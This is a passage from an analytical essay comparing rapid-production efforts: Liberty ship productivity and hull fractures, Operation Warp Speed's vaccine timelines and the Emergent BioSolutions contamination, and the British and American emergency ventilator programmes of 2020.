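Here *t* is calendar time and cumulative output stands for experience. The exponent γ averaged 0.23 across Rapping's estimates, so a yard with twice the experience produced about 17 per cent more with the same number of ways and hours (2^0.23 ≈ 1.17). Calendar time had no significant effect of its own, which seemed to rule out general technical progress. The economist Robert Lucas later called the Liberty programme the best evidence of on-the-job learning he knew.

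Peter Thompson found from records in the National Archives that the yards had changed while their workers gained experience. Rapping had measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, which hardly changed. But the first two authorisations at Calship, which paid for its ways, made up only about a third of the money the Commission eventually approved for the yard. Much of the rest went on prefabrication buildings, welding equipment and bigger cranes. Capital and experience rose so closely together (their logarithms had a correlation of 0.91) that either could explain the gains. When Thompson ran Rapping's equation on the Calship data, the exponent on cumulative output was 0.30, and when he used cumulative investment instead, its exponent was 0.34.

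Experience might still have been the underlying cause if it taught managers what to buy. Thompson replies that new orders prompted the spending. On 16 January 1942 Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and the Commission approved $2.8 million of new facilities the same day. The same happened that June with a contract for 60 ships and $1.9 million of facilities. New orders explain the timing of the spending well, but not the choice of equipment. Vickery went from yard to yard telling managers what other yards were doing better, and new equipment often followed, which looks a lot like managers learning what to buy.

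The 1997 working paper nevertheless concluded that other factors left no role for learning by doing. It attributed the 45 per cent fall in hours over Calship's first 20 ships to the unfinished state of the yard. For the later ships, extra capital explained most of the fall, and on average only about 5 per cent remained unexplained.

This conclusion is too strong. Thompson assumed that learning played no part in the first 20 ships, when people would be expected to learn fastest. The statistical method has a similar problem. To correct for errors in the capital data, Thompson predicted each ship's available capital partly from the number of ships the yard had already started. This is valid only if experience affected labour hours through capital alone, which is the point in dispute.

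The version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Thompson (2001), is more cautious. Its abstract no longer includes the claim that learning explains almost nothing. It presents new estimates of learning's contribution and says they are sensitive to the new capital data. It also says that yards achieved part of the measured gain at the expense of quality.

In 1945 the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed experience among the most important causes, but added that it would not have been decisive without spacious sites, large cranes and prefabrication. The first 16 Victory ships of one version took an average of 668,000 labor hours, fewer than the average for the first 769 Liberties. Either the workers' experience or the cranes could explain this, since both had stayed in the yards.

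Whether equipment or practice was the main constraint matters for planning a rapid increase in production. If it was equipment, Calship could have built ships faster from the start with more money up front. If it was practice, extra money would have helped less, and the best preparation would have been to build a few ships before the emergency. The evidence suggests that both played a part, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

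### Cracked hulls

On 16 January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new T2 tanker, broke almost in two while docked in calm water in Portland, Oregon. People heard the noise at least a mile away. The T2, like the Liberty ship, was a mass-produced welded ship. Ten ships, eight of them standard Liberties, had already suffered fractures that endangered or destroyed them, but none of those fractures had happened in full view of a city.

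By June 1946, 103 Liberties had suffered at least one fracture of this kind, known as Class I. Another 291 had less serious cracks that could have developed into dangerous ones. Together, these ships made up about one in seven Liberties. Complete losses were much rarer. A House subcommittee had counted five from structural failure by June 1944.

Several faults combined to cause the fractures. The hatches had square corners, which concentrated stress in the deck around them. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel became brittle in the cold. Welding also meant that a crack could run from one plate to the next and right around the ship, whereas in a riveted hull it often stopped at the edge of a plate.

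Bad welding gave cracks more places to start. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and a few welders filled joints with loose pieces of metal and covered them with a thin weld. At Calship, some unskilled welders got friends to take their qualifying tests. The American Bureau of Shipping also pushed for speed, telling inspectors and yards in early 1942 that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than the workmanship needed for full durability.

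Thompson found that Calship's fastest-built ships were the most likely to crack. Among ships begun before May 1943, as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the estimated chance of a fracture over two and a half years of service rose from almost zero to about one in three. Haste may not explain all of this relationship, because yards also cut hours by using automatic welding machines, which sometimes made weaker joints. An official investigation after the war attributed 25 per cent of fractures to workmanship alone and 20 per cent to both workmanship and design. It attributed the other 55 per cent to design so poor that perfect workmanship would have made little difference.

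The remedies were fairly simple. The Commission ordered design changes between February and April 1943, including rounded hatch corners. Workers also fitted existing ships with crack arresters, such as strong bars along the gunwale, where the deck meets the side. According to UNC Charlotte's engineering case study *Liberty Ship Fatigue Failures*, no ship with gunwale bars failed in service. Thompson estimates that for a ship built in 350,000 hours, the design changes cut the chance of a fracture from about one in three to one in ten.

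By the time these changes took effect, Calship had already started about 180 hulls. Testing a prototype at sea might not have prevented this. Thompson found that the risk of a fracture stayed roughly constant as a ship aged, so a bad ship would not necessarily fracture early. A one-in-three chance over two and a half years works out to about 0.16 fractures per ship per year. At that rate, a three-month trial of one ship would have had a 4 per cent chance of producing a fracture, while twenty ships sailing for six months would have had an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one.

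Rare defects of this kind therefore become apparent only after many units are in use. A programme can gain this experience by putting an early batch into service and monitoring it closely while production is still small. The Liberty programme gained it after the yards had reached high output, though it could still repair the ships in dock.

Accepting the risk of fractures was probably right. Thompson estimates the expected loss from fractures, in repairs and lost service, at no more than 3 per cent of the labour needed for the first ship. That estimate rests on rough assumptions and excludes crew deaths, but the shortage of ships was also causing deaths.

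### The effect on the rest of manufacturing

The success of the Liberty yards and aircraft plants has encouraged a view that the war made American industry as a whole more productive. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that mobilisation laid the foundations for post-war growth. Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, disagrees in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* (2017). He argues that what manufacturers learned by mass-producing ships and munitions had little use afterwards, because demand for that mix of products never returned.

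*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field's article in the *Economic History Review*, reports that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth in total. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4 per cent a year. Field argues that economists' attention to learning by doing has hidden the harm done by sudden changes in what factories made.

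The best evidence on the other side is Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants became more productive when demand rose, but it is compatible with Field's result. Ilzetzki studied only production lines that were already running, while Field's totals include the losses from dropping familiar products, retraining workers and waiting for materials. A plant could therefore quickly improve at making its new product while manufacturing as a whole got less output from its workers and machines.

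Field's result is uncertain too, because it depends on how statisticians value goods such as bombers and warships, which had no ordinary market price. It also measures efficiency, which was not the government's main aim in 1942. Still, the efficiency losses were large enough to count as a drawback of building quickly. Shipyards competed with other war industries for steel, copper, machine tools and engines, so some of the losses from delivering a ship early occurred at factories that never worked on it.

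## Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccine makers had to save time in testing, where a new vaccine normally spends years, whereas the Liberty yards had saved nearly all of theirs in production. *Disease X ver1.0*, which an Australian team wrote early in the pandemic while working on its own vaccine, puts the typical time from conception to licence at 10 to 20 years, and the fastest until then at five. In 2020 the work took 11 months, from 11 January, when Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, to 14 December, when American health workers gave the country's first doses outside a trial.

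Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense announced it on 15 May 2020 and ran it together. Its officials picked vaccine candidates, paid for trials and factories, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The most detailed public account of how vaccine companies saved time is *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress.

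### Where the time went

Moderna designed its vaccine with scientists at the US National Institutes of Health. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, they settled on the vaccine's sequence two days after the virus's sequence was published, and the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine on 18 December, a week after the one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech.

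| Step for the Moderna vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Preparing the first human trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

Testing was on the critical path throughout. Human trials took 259 of the 342 days, about three quarters, even after the company had compressed them.

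### Overlapping the tests

Companies normally test a vaccine in cells and animals and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 involves dozens or hundreds of people, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands. Two companies told GAO that they run these steps in order partly to limit their financial risk, because later phases cost more and they can use each result to decide whether to pay for the next. A company can skip the waiting meant to limit financial risk if somebody accepts the possible loss.

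Much of the time saved came from shortening the gaps between trials. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3. For its COVID-19 vaccine it took three weeks, which saved about five months without shortening any trial. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1.

At least three of the six companies in the programme also started human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same platform, the basic technology for provoking an immune response. One company decided it needed no new toxicology studies because it had more than ten earlier ones on its platform, none of which had raised a safety concern. FDA guidance of June 2020 allowed companies to use such data where the law and the science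 permitted it. Some of the animal studies were still under way in January 2021, after FDA had authorised two vaccines.

Another company saved time by skipping the search for the smallest effective dose. It chose a dose that volunteers tolerated and that was likely to work, accepting that it might be larger than necessary. A larger dose could reduce supply because each batch would vaccinate fewer people.

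The pandemic itself shortened phase 3. Some volunteers received the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers had to wait until enough of them had fallen ill to compare the two groups. The number of cases is roughly:

*cases = volunteers × share falling ill each month × months*

Pfizer's trial had about 43,500 volunteers and recorded 170 COVID-19 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95 per cent. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many people, to collect the same number of cases.

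Recruiting volunteers on this scale depended on existing organisations. NIH merged its research networks, including one built for AIDS, and added military and veterans' hospitals. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes this use of existing resources as the key to setting up the trials quickly.

Production overlapped with testing too. Manufacturers usually increase output after approval, but five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production by January 2021, when the FDA had authorised only two vaccines. This meant that doses were ready when approval came, though it did not speed up approval itself.

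### What they did not shorten

In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci quotes Moncef Slaoui, the former drug company executive who led the programme's science, as saying that his team separated the steps it could accelerate from those it should not. All six companies tested safety and immune response in a small number of volunteers before starting a large trial. The FDA decided in advance that a vaccine had to be more than 50 per cent effective and that the results had to make an efficacy below 30 per cent very unlikely. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that companies applied with more efficacy data than is typical for a vaccine.

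FDA released the first vaccines under emergency use authorisation, a legal power to allow an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. The law requires only a reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, FDA also asked for clear and compelling evidence from phase 3 trials. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine in three weeks and fully licensed it in August 2021, so emergency authorisation put the vaccine into use about eight months earlier.

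The main concession was a shorter safety follow-up. An application for a full licence typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose. In December 2020 the FDA accepted a median of about two months. Most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination, so the extra risk was fairly small. Extra money could not have shortened the two months further, because side effects take time to appear.

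Neither two months nor six would have revealed the rarest side effects. Early monitoring found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, the roughly 43,000 vaccine doses given in Pfizer's trial would have produced about half a case. As with the Liberty ships, rare faults became visible only with wide use, but this time officials were looking for them from the start. They later linked vaccines based on adenoviruses, a family of common cold viruses, to rare blood clots.

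### Research finished before the emergency

Moderna and NIH could choose a design in two days because scientists had already solved most of the hard problems. All the vaccines in the programme train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making the spike. Tiny fat particles called lipid nanoparticles carry the RNA into the recipient's cells, which make the protein. Manufacturers make the ingredients chemically, without growing a virus or cells, so they can adapt the vaccine to a new disease mainly by changing the RNA sequence. Researchers had worked on this technology for many years, although regulators had not yet licensed an mRNA vaccine.

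The spike was a harder problem because it changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and the most powerful antibodies recognise its original shape. Research on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections, showed from 2013 that locking a similar protein in its original shape produced a better immune response. By 2017, scientists studying earlier coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, had found that changing two of the spike's amino acids kept it in that shape. In January 2020 they compared the new virus's sequence with those of the older viruses and made the same two changes.

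Janssen, the drug-making arm of Johnson & Johnson, also had a head start because it used the platform it had developed for an Ebola vaccine, and all six companies told GAO that earlier work on their platforms had helped. But preparation did not guarantee success. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, also combined mRNA with the stabilised spike, but its vaccine was only 47 per cent effective.

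The 338 days therefore cover adapting a nearly finished technology to a new virus, while the usual 10 to 20 years include much of the basic work that scientists had completed before 2020. If the virus had belonged to an unstudied family, the design stage would probably have taken far longer, and Warp Speed's money could not have made up for the missing years of research.

### Six candidates

Officials narrowed about 100 possible vaccines to 14 and then to eight, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021). They planned to back two vaccines on each of four platforms, so that a problem with one technology would not stop the programme, but ended up with six on three platforms. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) is the source for the numbers of doses ordered.

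| Company | Platform | Large trial began | US authorisation | Doses ordered by October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020 | December 2020 | 600 million |
| Moderna | mRNA | July 2020 | December 2020 | 500 million |
| Janssen | Adenovirus | September 2020 | February 2021 | 100 million |
| AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | August 2020 | None by January 2022 | 300 million |
| Novavax | Protein | December 2020 | None by January 2022 | 100 million |
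| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | May 2021 | None by January 2022 | 100 million |

Three of the six candidates were ready in time to be used in the first vaccinations. AstraZeneca's vaccine was approved in Britain and the European Union but not in the United States. If each candidate had had a 50 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would have been 98 per cent. The true figure was probably lower, because all six targeted the same spike protein.

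The two protein vaccines came last, even though they used the only one of the three platforms that GAO considered proven. The builders of the Liberty ship had saved time by choosing an old engine that many firms could make, but a vaccine programme limited to the oldest technology would have taken much longer, because the newer mRNA vaccines were quicker to make. Officials could not have known this in May 2020, which is a good argument for having paid for both old and new technologies.

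HHS and the Department of Defense had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $29.8 billion by the end of September 2021. By October 2021 they had ordered 1.7 billion doses, including 500 million of vaccines that FDA had not authorised. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that Merck and IAVI, a non-profit research organisation, received development money without an order for doses.

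### Doses against targets

At the launch, Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury later judged too high by an order of magnitude. The official goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021 but no clear date for the full amount. In an article that August, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, Slaoui and a colleague gave a target of 300 million in the first half of 2021. Under their contracts, Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver only 55 million doses between them by the end of 2020.

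Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million goal. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that the government had distributed about 180.6 million by 27 March. The government expected to have enough for every American adult by the end of May. At the average rate between the January and March counts, the total would have passed 300 million in late May. May 2021 is therefore a reasonable date for the useful quantity, and the programme probably met its goal if the deadline was the middle of 2021.

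The need date is 31 January 2020, when the Secretary of HHS declared a public health emergency. The go-ahead date is less certain, because the government gave Moderna $483 million in April, a month before it announced Warp Speed.

| Clock starts at | Months to first doses (December 2020) | Months to useful quantity (May 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency, January 2020 | 11 | 16 |
| Award to Moderna, April 2020 | 8 | 13 |
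| Warp Speed announced, May 2020 | 7 | 12 |

Pfizer accounted for much of the early shortfall. Its contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020, and in late summer the company raised its estimate to 50 million. By early December it was promising 22 million, but it released 16 million. Officials told NPR that they learned of the problem late because the contract gave them little right to check. Pfizer says it kept them informed. It blamed the shortfall on slow growth in the supply of raw materials and a trial that finished later than expected.

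Delivery to patients was slower still. Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* reports that by 30 December the government had shipped 12.4 million doses and health workers had given 2.8 million, against a goal of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of the year.

Shortages held back vaccine production in several places. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. A fire at an American factory delayed one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign factory forced production of the same material to move. The industry also had too few plants that could seal vaccine into vials and syringes.

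By December 2020 officials had used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. The ratings let one company get lipids, bags and filters ahead of other buyers, but another said its suppliers found them disruptive. Pentagon staff wrote in the programme's handbook that the act was "not a miracle solution", and that filling vials with COVID-19 vaccine left less capacity for other life-saving medicines.

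Staff were also scarce. One vaccine plant struggled to fill middle and senior management posts, much as aircraft makers had in the 1940s. The Department of Defense lent 16 people to do quality control at two sites, and the State Department sped up visas for engineers who had to install foreign equipment.

The programme ran without a reliable master schedule. When GAO examined the schedule in mid-2021, it could not find a valid critical path. About 41 per cent of the unfinished tasks had no link to other tasks, and according to the schedule, one phase 3 trial could have started 667 days late without delaying the finished vaccine. Officials relied instead on frequent meetings with each company, held daily at the busiest time. The meetings were probably enough to manage six well-funded companies, but the lack of a reliable schedule made it harder to tell which delays mattered.

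### Contamination in Baltimore

The rush to start production led the government to use a factory that was not ready. On 24 May 2020, nine days after announcing Warp Speed, it awarded Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Federal inspectors had visited the company's Baltimore plant the month before and found untrained staff and poor protection against contamination. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, is the fullest account.

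In June 2020 FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine there in late July anyway. Most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Microbes ruined seven batches in October and November. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own vaccine because workers had not properly decontaminated or disposed of waste. The government stopped production in April, and FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2021) recorded that there was "no assurance" that other batches had escaped contamination.

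Before the halt, Emergent's plant had made about 480 million doses. Emergent or its customers discarded about 240 million because of poor quality, and another 60 million expired in quarantine. The FDA eventually cleared the remaining 180 million. Emergent restarted production in August 2021 and made about 225 million more doses, all of which proved unusable. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, puts the total waste at more than 525 million doses, about eight times what the whole programme had released by the end of January 2021.

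The investigators also found that Emergent employees removed warning tags from two containers of suspect vaccine about an hour before an FDA tour. Emergent responded that the report contained "nothing new" and that the company had been open with the FDA and Congress, according to 13News Now. HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying $330 million.

The Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines both succeeded in their trials. The waste came from starting at-risk production before the plant had fixed known faults. Delaying production by a few months for repairs and training might have done little harm, since FDA did not authorise the Johnson & Johnson vaccine until February 2021 and never authorised AstraZeneca's during the programme. The waste did limited damage to the American vaccination campaign because Pfizer and Moderna were supplying most of the doses from other plants.

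### How much of the speed came from the programme

Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no US federal money for development. Fortune (2020) reported that Pfizer and BioNTech began human tests in April 2020, before the government announced Warp Speed, and that Germany gave BioNTech $445 million in September. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company had risked at least $1.5 billion of its own, according to PolitiFact. The US government's main contribution was a promise in July 2020 to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

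Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. CNN's *Fact-checking the battle for credit over Pfizer's vaccine announcement* (2020) reports the views of four, three of whom thought the programme had helped. Robert Wachter, of the University of California, San Francisco, argued that guaranteed purchases had removed much of the financial risk. Michael Mina, of Harvard, thought worldwide demand was so strong that Pfizer would have followed the same path without an agreement. The timing supports Mina's view, since HHS announced the deal only five days before Pfizer's phase 3 trial began, when the company had already been testing the vaccine in people for about three months. However, Pfizer may have counted on an order before then.

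Pfizer's chief executive, Bourla, says in Scrip's *How Pfizer Crafted Its Own ‘Operation Warp Speed’ For The COVID-19 Vaccine* that the company could not have run its vaccine trial so quickly without the digital systems it had built a year and a half earlier. He has also suggested that officials were slow to clear obstacles because Pfizer had refused development money, according to Citeline's *Pfizer’s Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed*. Bourla has an obvious interest in this account, but the early start of human trials supports part of it.

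Moderna is a better example of what federal support could do. NIH scientists helped design its vaccine, and the government committed $955 million to the vaccine in two awards, in addition to paying for doses. Moderna was much smaller than Pfizer, yet it began its large trial on the same day and won authorisation only a week later. On its own, it probably could not have paid for a 30,000-person trial and large-scale production that quickly.

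The programme therefore probably did little to bring forward the first dose, which would have come from Pfizer at about the same time anyway. It had a much larger effect on the supply of a useful quantity of vaccine. Moderna and Janssen, which both took federal development money, accounted for half of the 1.2 billion doses of authorised vaccine that the government had ordered by October 2021.

Operation Warp Speed helped through its organisation as well as its money. Vaccine developers consulted for *Maintaining Warp Speed* preferred the programme's central leadership to the government's earlier, fragmented system. *Maintaining Warp Speed* also criticises the programme for being temporary, reactive and specific to one disease. When officials announced the programme in May 2020, Moderna had already been testing its vaccine in people for two months.

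## Emergency ventilators in 2020

A ventilator pushes air and extra oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In March 2020, officials in Britain and the United States feared that hospitals would have far too few ventilators for the expected number of COVID-19 patients. Both governments turned to car makers and other manufacturers. Unlike the vaccine developers, these companies could start from a finished product. Some modified existing ventilators or scaled up their production, while others designed new ones. In Britain both groups had the same buyer, deadline and regulator, so their results can be used to compare adapting a design with starting afresh fairly directly.

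### The British requirement

At the beginning of March 2020, NHS planners estimated that England might need up to 90,000 beds with mechanical ventilators in a reasonable worst case. England's hospitals had at most about 7,400 ventilators. Both figures come from *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

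On 12 March the government's emergency committee recognised an immediate need for more ventilators. The next day the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government, launched the Ventilator Challenge, which aimed for 30,000 machines within two weeks. Officials later told ministers that the target was never meant to be achievable, only to "wake up the industry". The government could have started earlier, because on 12 February planners had already put the worst case at 59,000 beds. A parliamentary committee criticised the delay, according to Wired-GOV's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*.

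The UK's requirements for emergency ventilators rose while designers were working to meet them. The health department's first specification, issued on 14 March, described a very basic machine. Four days later the medical devices regulator, the MHRA, replaced it with a more demanding one. The UK government's *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* (2020) lists seven revisions by 10 April, including one that added software safety requirements. The last revision gave more weight to clearing fluid from patients' lungs and helping them start breathing on their own again, because doctors had learned more about the disease.

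The MHRA told the auditors that approval could take 18 to 24 months in normal times. Draeger, a German manufacturer, said a ventilator with several modes took five to seven years to go from concept to market. During the emergency, the MHRA could authorise a machine without the usual certification if hospitals urgently needed it and had no certified alternative.

### Eighteen devices

The Cabinet Office screened more than 5,000 offers of help. A panel of doctors, regulators and officials considered 24 devices in detail, and 18 received financial support.

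| Starting point | Devices supported | Devices bought | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing products | 3 | 3 | 3,492 |
| Modified from or based on existing products | 6 | 1 | 11,662 |
| New mechanical ventilators | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| New non-invasive devices | 3 | 1 | 10,000 ordered |

All 15,154 mechanical ventilators from the Challenge came from existing or modified designs. The only new design the government bought was a simpler breathing aid from University College London and Mercedes, for patients who can still breathe on their own. The health department took over that project at the end of March.

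The government bought one of the six adapted designs and none of the six new mechanical ventilators, a difference too small to be strong evidence for adapting designs. Existing products were the safe choice, since all three succeeded, but they provided less than a quarter of the output, and the programme depended heavily on the one successful adaptation.

The Challenge cost about £277 million before tax. Of this, £113 million went on design work, parts and factory capacity for machines the government never bought. The audit's figures add up to about £63 million for the five abandoned adaptations and about £36 million for the new designs. Most of the rest went on parts for extra units of the successful adaptation. This spending came from backing several candidates in parallel, and it would have been higher if the Cabinet Office had not recovered about £36 million by cancelling orders and selling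 components.

### Penlon's adapted machine

The successful adaptation came from Penlon, a small company that normally made 40 to 50 machines a month. After the Prime Minister appealed to industry on 16 March, Penlon offered a simplified version of its anaesthesia ventilator, called the ESO2. The Cabinet Office connected Penlon with a consortium that included Ford, Airbus, Siemens and McLaren. In its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the consortium says its members had begun work at their own financial risk. They first planned to help Smiths Medical make more of its Parapac ventilators, and officials approached them about Penlon's machine on 20 March.

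The government ordered 5,000 ESO2s on 26 March and another 10,000 three days later. After MHRA approval, Penlon dispatched the first on 13 April, 28 days after the Prime Minister's appeal.

Parts were a major difficulty because each machine had 582 of them. The government agreed to pay for enough to build 30,000 machines, about 17.5 million parts. The consortium identified the scarcest ones early and placed large orders, which helped it get ahead of other buyers. Output rose in May as the MHRA approved more factories, and the consortium finished in early July after averaging almost a thousand machines a week.

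Building ventilators domestically was faster than buying them abroad. By the end of June, the Challenge had produced about 12,300 ventilators, while the health department had received about 2,600 from its own purchases. Foreign suppliers were also raising their prices. The department paid about £9,000 each for one Chinese model in March and about £50,000 each in early April, although the second price included transport.

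### Why the government dropped Dyson's ventilator

Dyson, best known for vacuum cleaners, worked with the technology company TTP on a new ventilator called the CoVent. Dyson's *Covid-19 Pandemic* says that more than 450 engineers put aside other projects and that government specifications kept changing. They had a machine within 30 days, according to Dyson's *Ventilator Update 24 April 2020* (2020), but it was still in testing. Penlon dispatched its first approved machine in about the same time.

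On 22 April the expert panel recommended dropping the CoVent and several other devices because they were unlikely to meet the regulatory standard in time to deliver many units by the end of June. Two days later, Dyson announced that Britain no longer needed its machine. Ministers still kept the CoVent and four other devices in the programme for another two weeks, a cheap way to keep the options open at up to £250,000 per device. They ended support on 8 May, by which time three suppliers looked able to provide enough machines.

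Accounts differ on how good the CoVent was. The UK government's *Ventilator Challenge hailed a success as UK production finishes* lists it among four designs that met the MHRA's performance requirements but were not bought. But Michael Gove, the minister who ran the Cabinet Office, later told the Covid inquiry that it "did not get through testing", according to the BBC's *Michael Gove denies trying to circumvent Dyson ventilator checks*. The two statements may refer to different things, since a prototype can perform well before the regulator has approved its documents and factory.

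The CoVent was most likely abandoned because it came too late, when the government was reducing its order. The Cabinet Office believed that five of the abandoned machines, three of them new designs, could have won approval with more time. If demand had stayed high, the government might well have bought some of them.

### General Motors and Ventec

In the United States, General Motors (GM) worked with Ventec Life Systems, an experienced ventilator maker, to build Ventec's V+Pro at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The first machines went to two hospitals in Illinois, and Respiratory Therapy dates the third shipment to 18 April. General Motors (2020) says the partners went from an introductory phone call to delivery in one month.

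The federal government announced a $489.4 million contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators on 8 April. It used the Defense Production Act to give the order priority, but GM had already said it would build ventilators with or without such an order (Michigan Public, 2020). GM delivered the last ventilator on 31 August. By its count, the job took 154 days, which puts the start at 30 March, nine days before the contract was announced.

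The American need date is harder to fix, but the best candidate is 24 March, when the FDA opened an emergency route for authorising ventilators. A reasonable date for the useful quantity in Britain is 3 August, when the total stock from all sources reached the government's target of 30,000. For GM, the corresponding date is the end of the contract.

| Clock starts at | Days to first unit | Days to useful quantity |
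|---|---|---|
| Britain: need recognised, 12 March | 32 | 144 |
| Britain: first Penlon order, 26 March | 18 | 130 |
| United States: FDA emergency route, 24 March | At most 25 | 160 |
| United States: GM contract, 8 April | At most 10 | 145 |

Both programmes produced a first unit about a month after the need date, then took almost four months or more to reach a useful quantity. Like the aircraft and shipbuilding programmes, they spent most of their time increasing production, even though a ventilator is small enough to fit beside a bed.

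GM's contract came to about $16,300 per ventilator. Ford built another 50,000 under a $336 million contract, according to HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020). That is about $6,700 each. Totals like these can mislead because they count very different machines together. *National Estimates of Increase in US Mechanical Ventilator Supply* (Tsai, Orav and colleagues, 2022) describes a federal plan to buy as many as 200,000 ventilators "of varying functionality".

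### NASA's VITAL

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed a ventilator, VITAL, in 37 days. To make it easy to manufacture, they used about a seventh as many parts as a traditional ventilator and chose parts that suppliers already had, according to Caltech's *Eight US Manufacturers Selected to Make NASA COVID-19 Ventilator* (2020). They also relaxed the requirements. The device was only for COVID-19 patients and, according to JPL, would last three to four months.

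Mount Sinai hospital in New York tested the VITAL prototype on 21 April, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 30 April. This is good evidence that a new design can pass an emergency review within weeks. But NASA had no factory ready to build it. More than 100 manufacturers applied for a free licence, and NASA JPL's *Eight US Manufacturers Selected to Make NASA COVID-19 Ventilator* (2020) named the American licensees on 29 May. By then, GM had been delivering ventilators for about six weeks.

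It is unclear how many VITAL machines ever treated a patient. NASA's announcements from that spring report licences and authorisations, but not how many machines reached hospitals. The licensees still had to set up production, and government demand was falling. At about the time GM finished its order, the American government cancelled some of its remaining contracts because the national stockpile was full, with nearly 120,000 ventilators, according to KFF Health News' *With Stockpile Full, HHS Cancels Ventilator Contracts*. The 37-day figure measures only the time to a prototype, so it is not comparable with GM's 154 days for 30,000 finished machines.

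### Quality under pressure

Some of the ventilators Britain bought abroad were unsuitable for intensive care. The health department paid about £2.2 million for 750 Chinese transport ventilators, which are meant for ambulances, hoping intensive care units could use them. It released them without the usual review at a specialist NHS facility, then withdrew them after doctors tested them and judged them unsuitable. It also cancelled another 1,250. Foreign suppliers usually wanted payment in advance, so the government had little leverage over quality.

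Testing of the Challenge's own designs relied on very few people. The person who wrote the test reports for the independent centre, MD-TEC, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the reports were entirely one person's work and had no external review. Manufacturers could point out factual errors. Two daughters of the tester, both history students, helped with administration and training videos. The government was using the reports to choose between ventilators, and this arrangement left little protection against a mistake, although that does not mean the results were wrong.

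The government also took on much of the legal risk. Because there was no time for the normal certification tests, it protected the Penlon and Smiths consortia against many claims over defective products. To limit the danger, officials sensibly told hospitals to use fully certified ventilators before the emergency machines.

### Ventilators after the peak

British demand for ventilators peaked around 14 April, the day after Penlon's first dispatch. England then had 6,818 ventilator beds, of which 2,938 were empty. By that week Britain as a whole had gained about 1,800 ventilators. Around 1,200 were on loan from private hospitals and other private owners, 400 were new purchases, and only 200 came from the Challenge.

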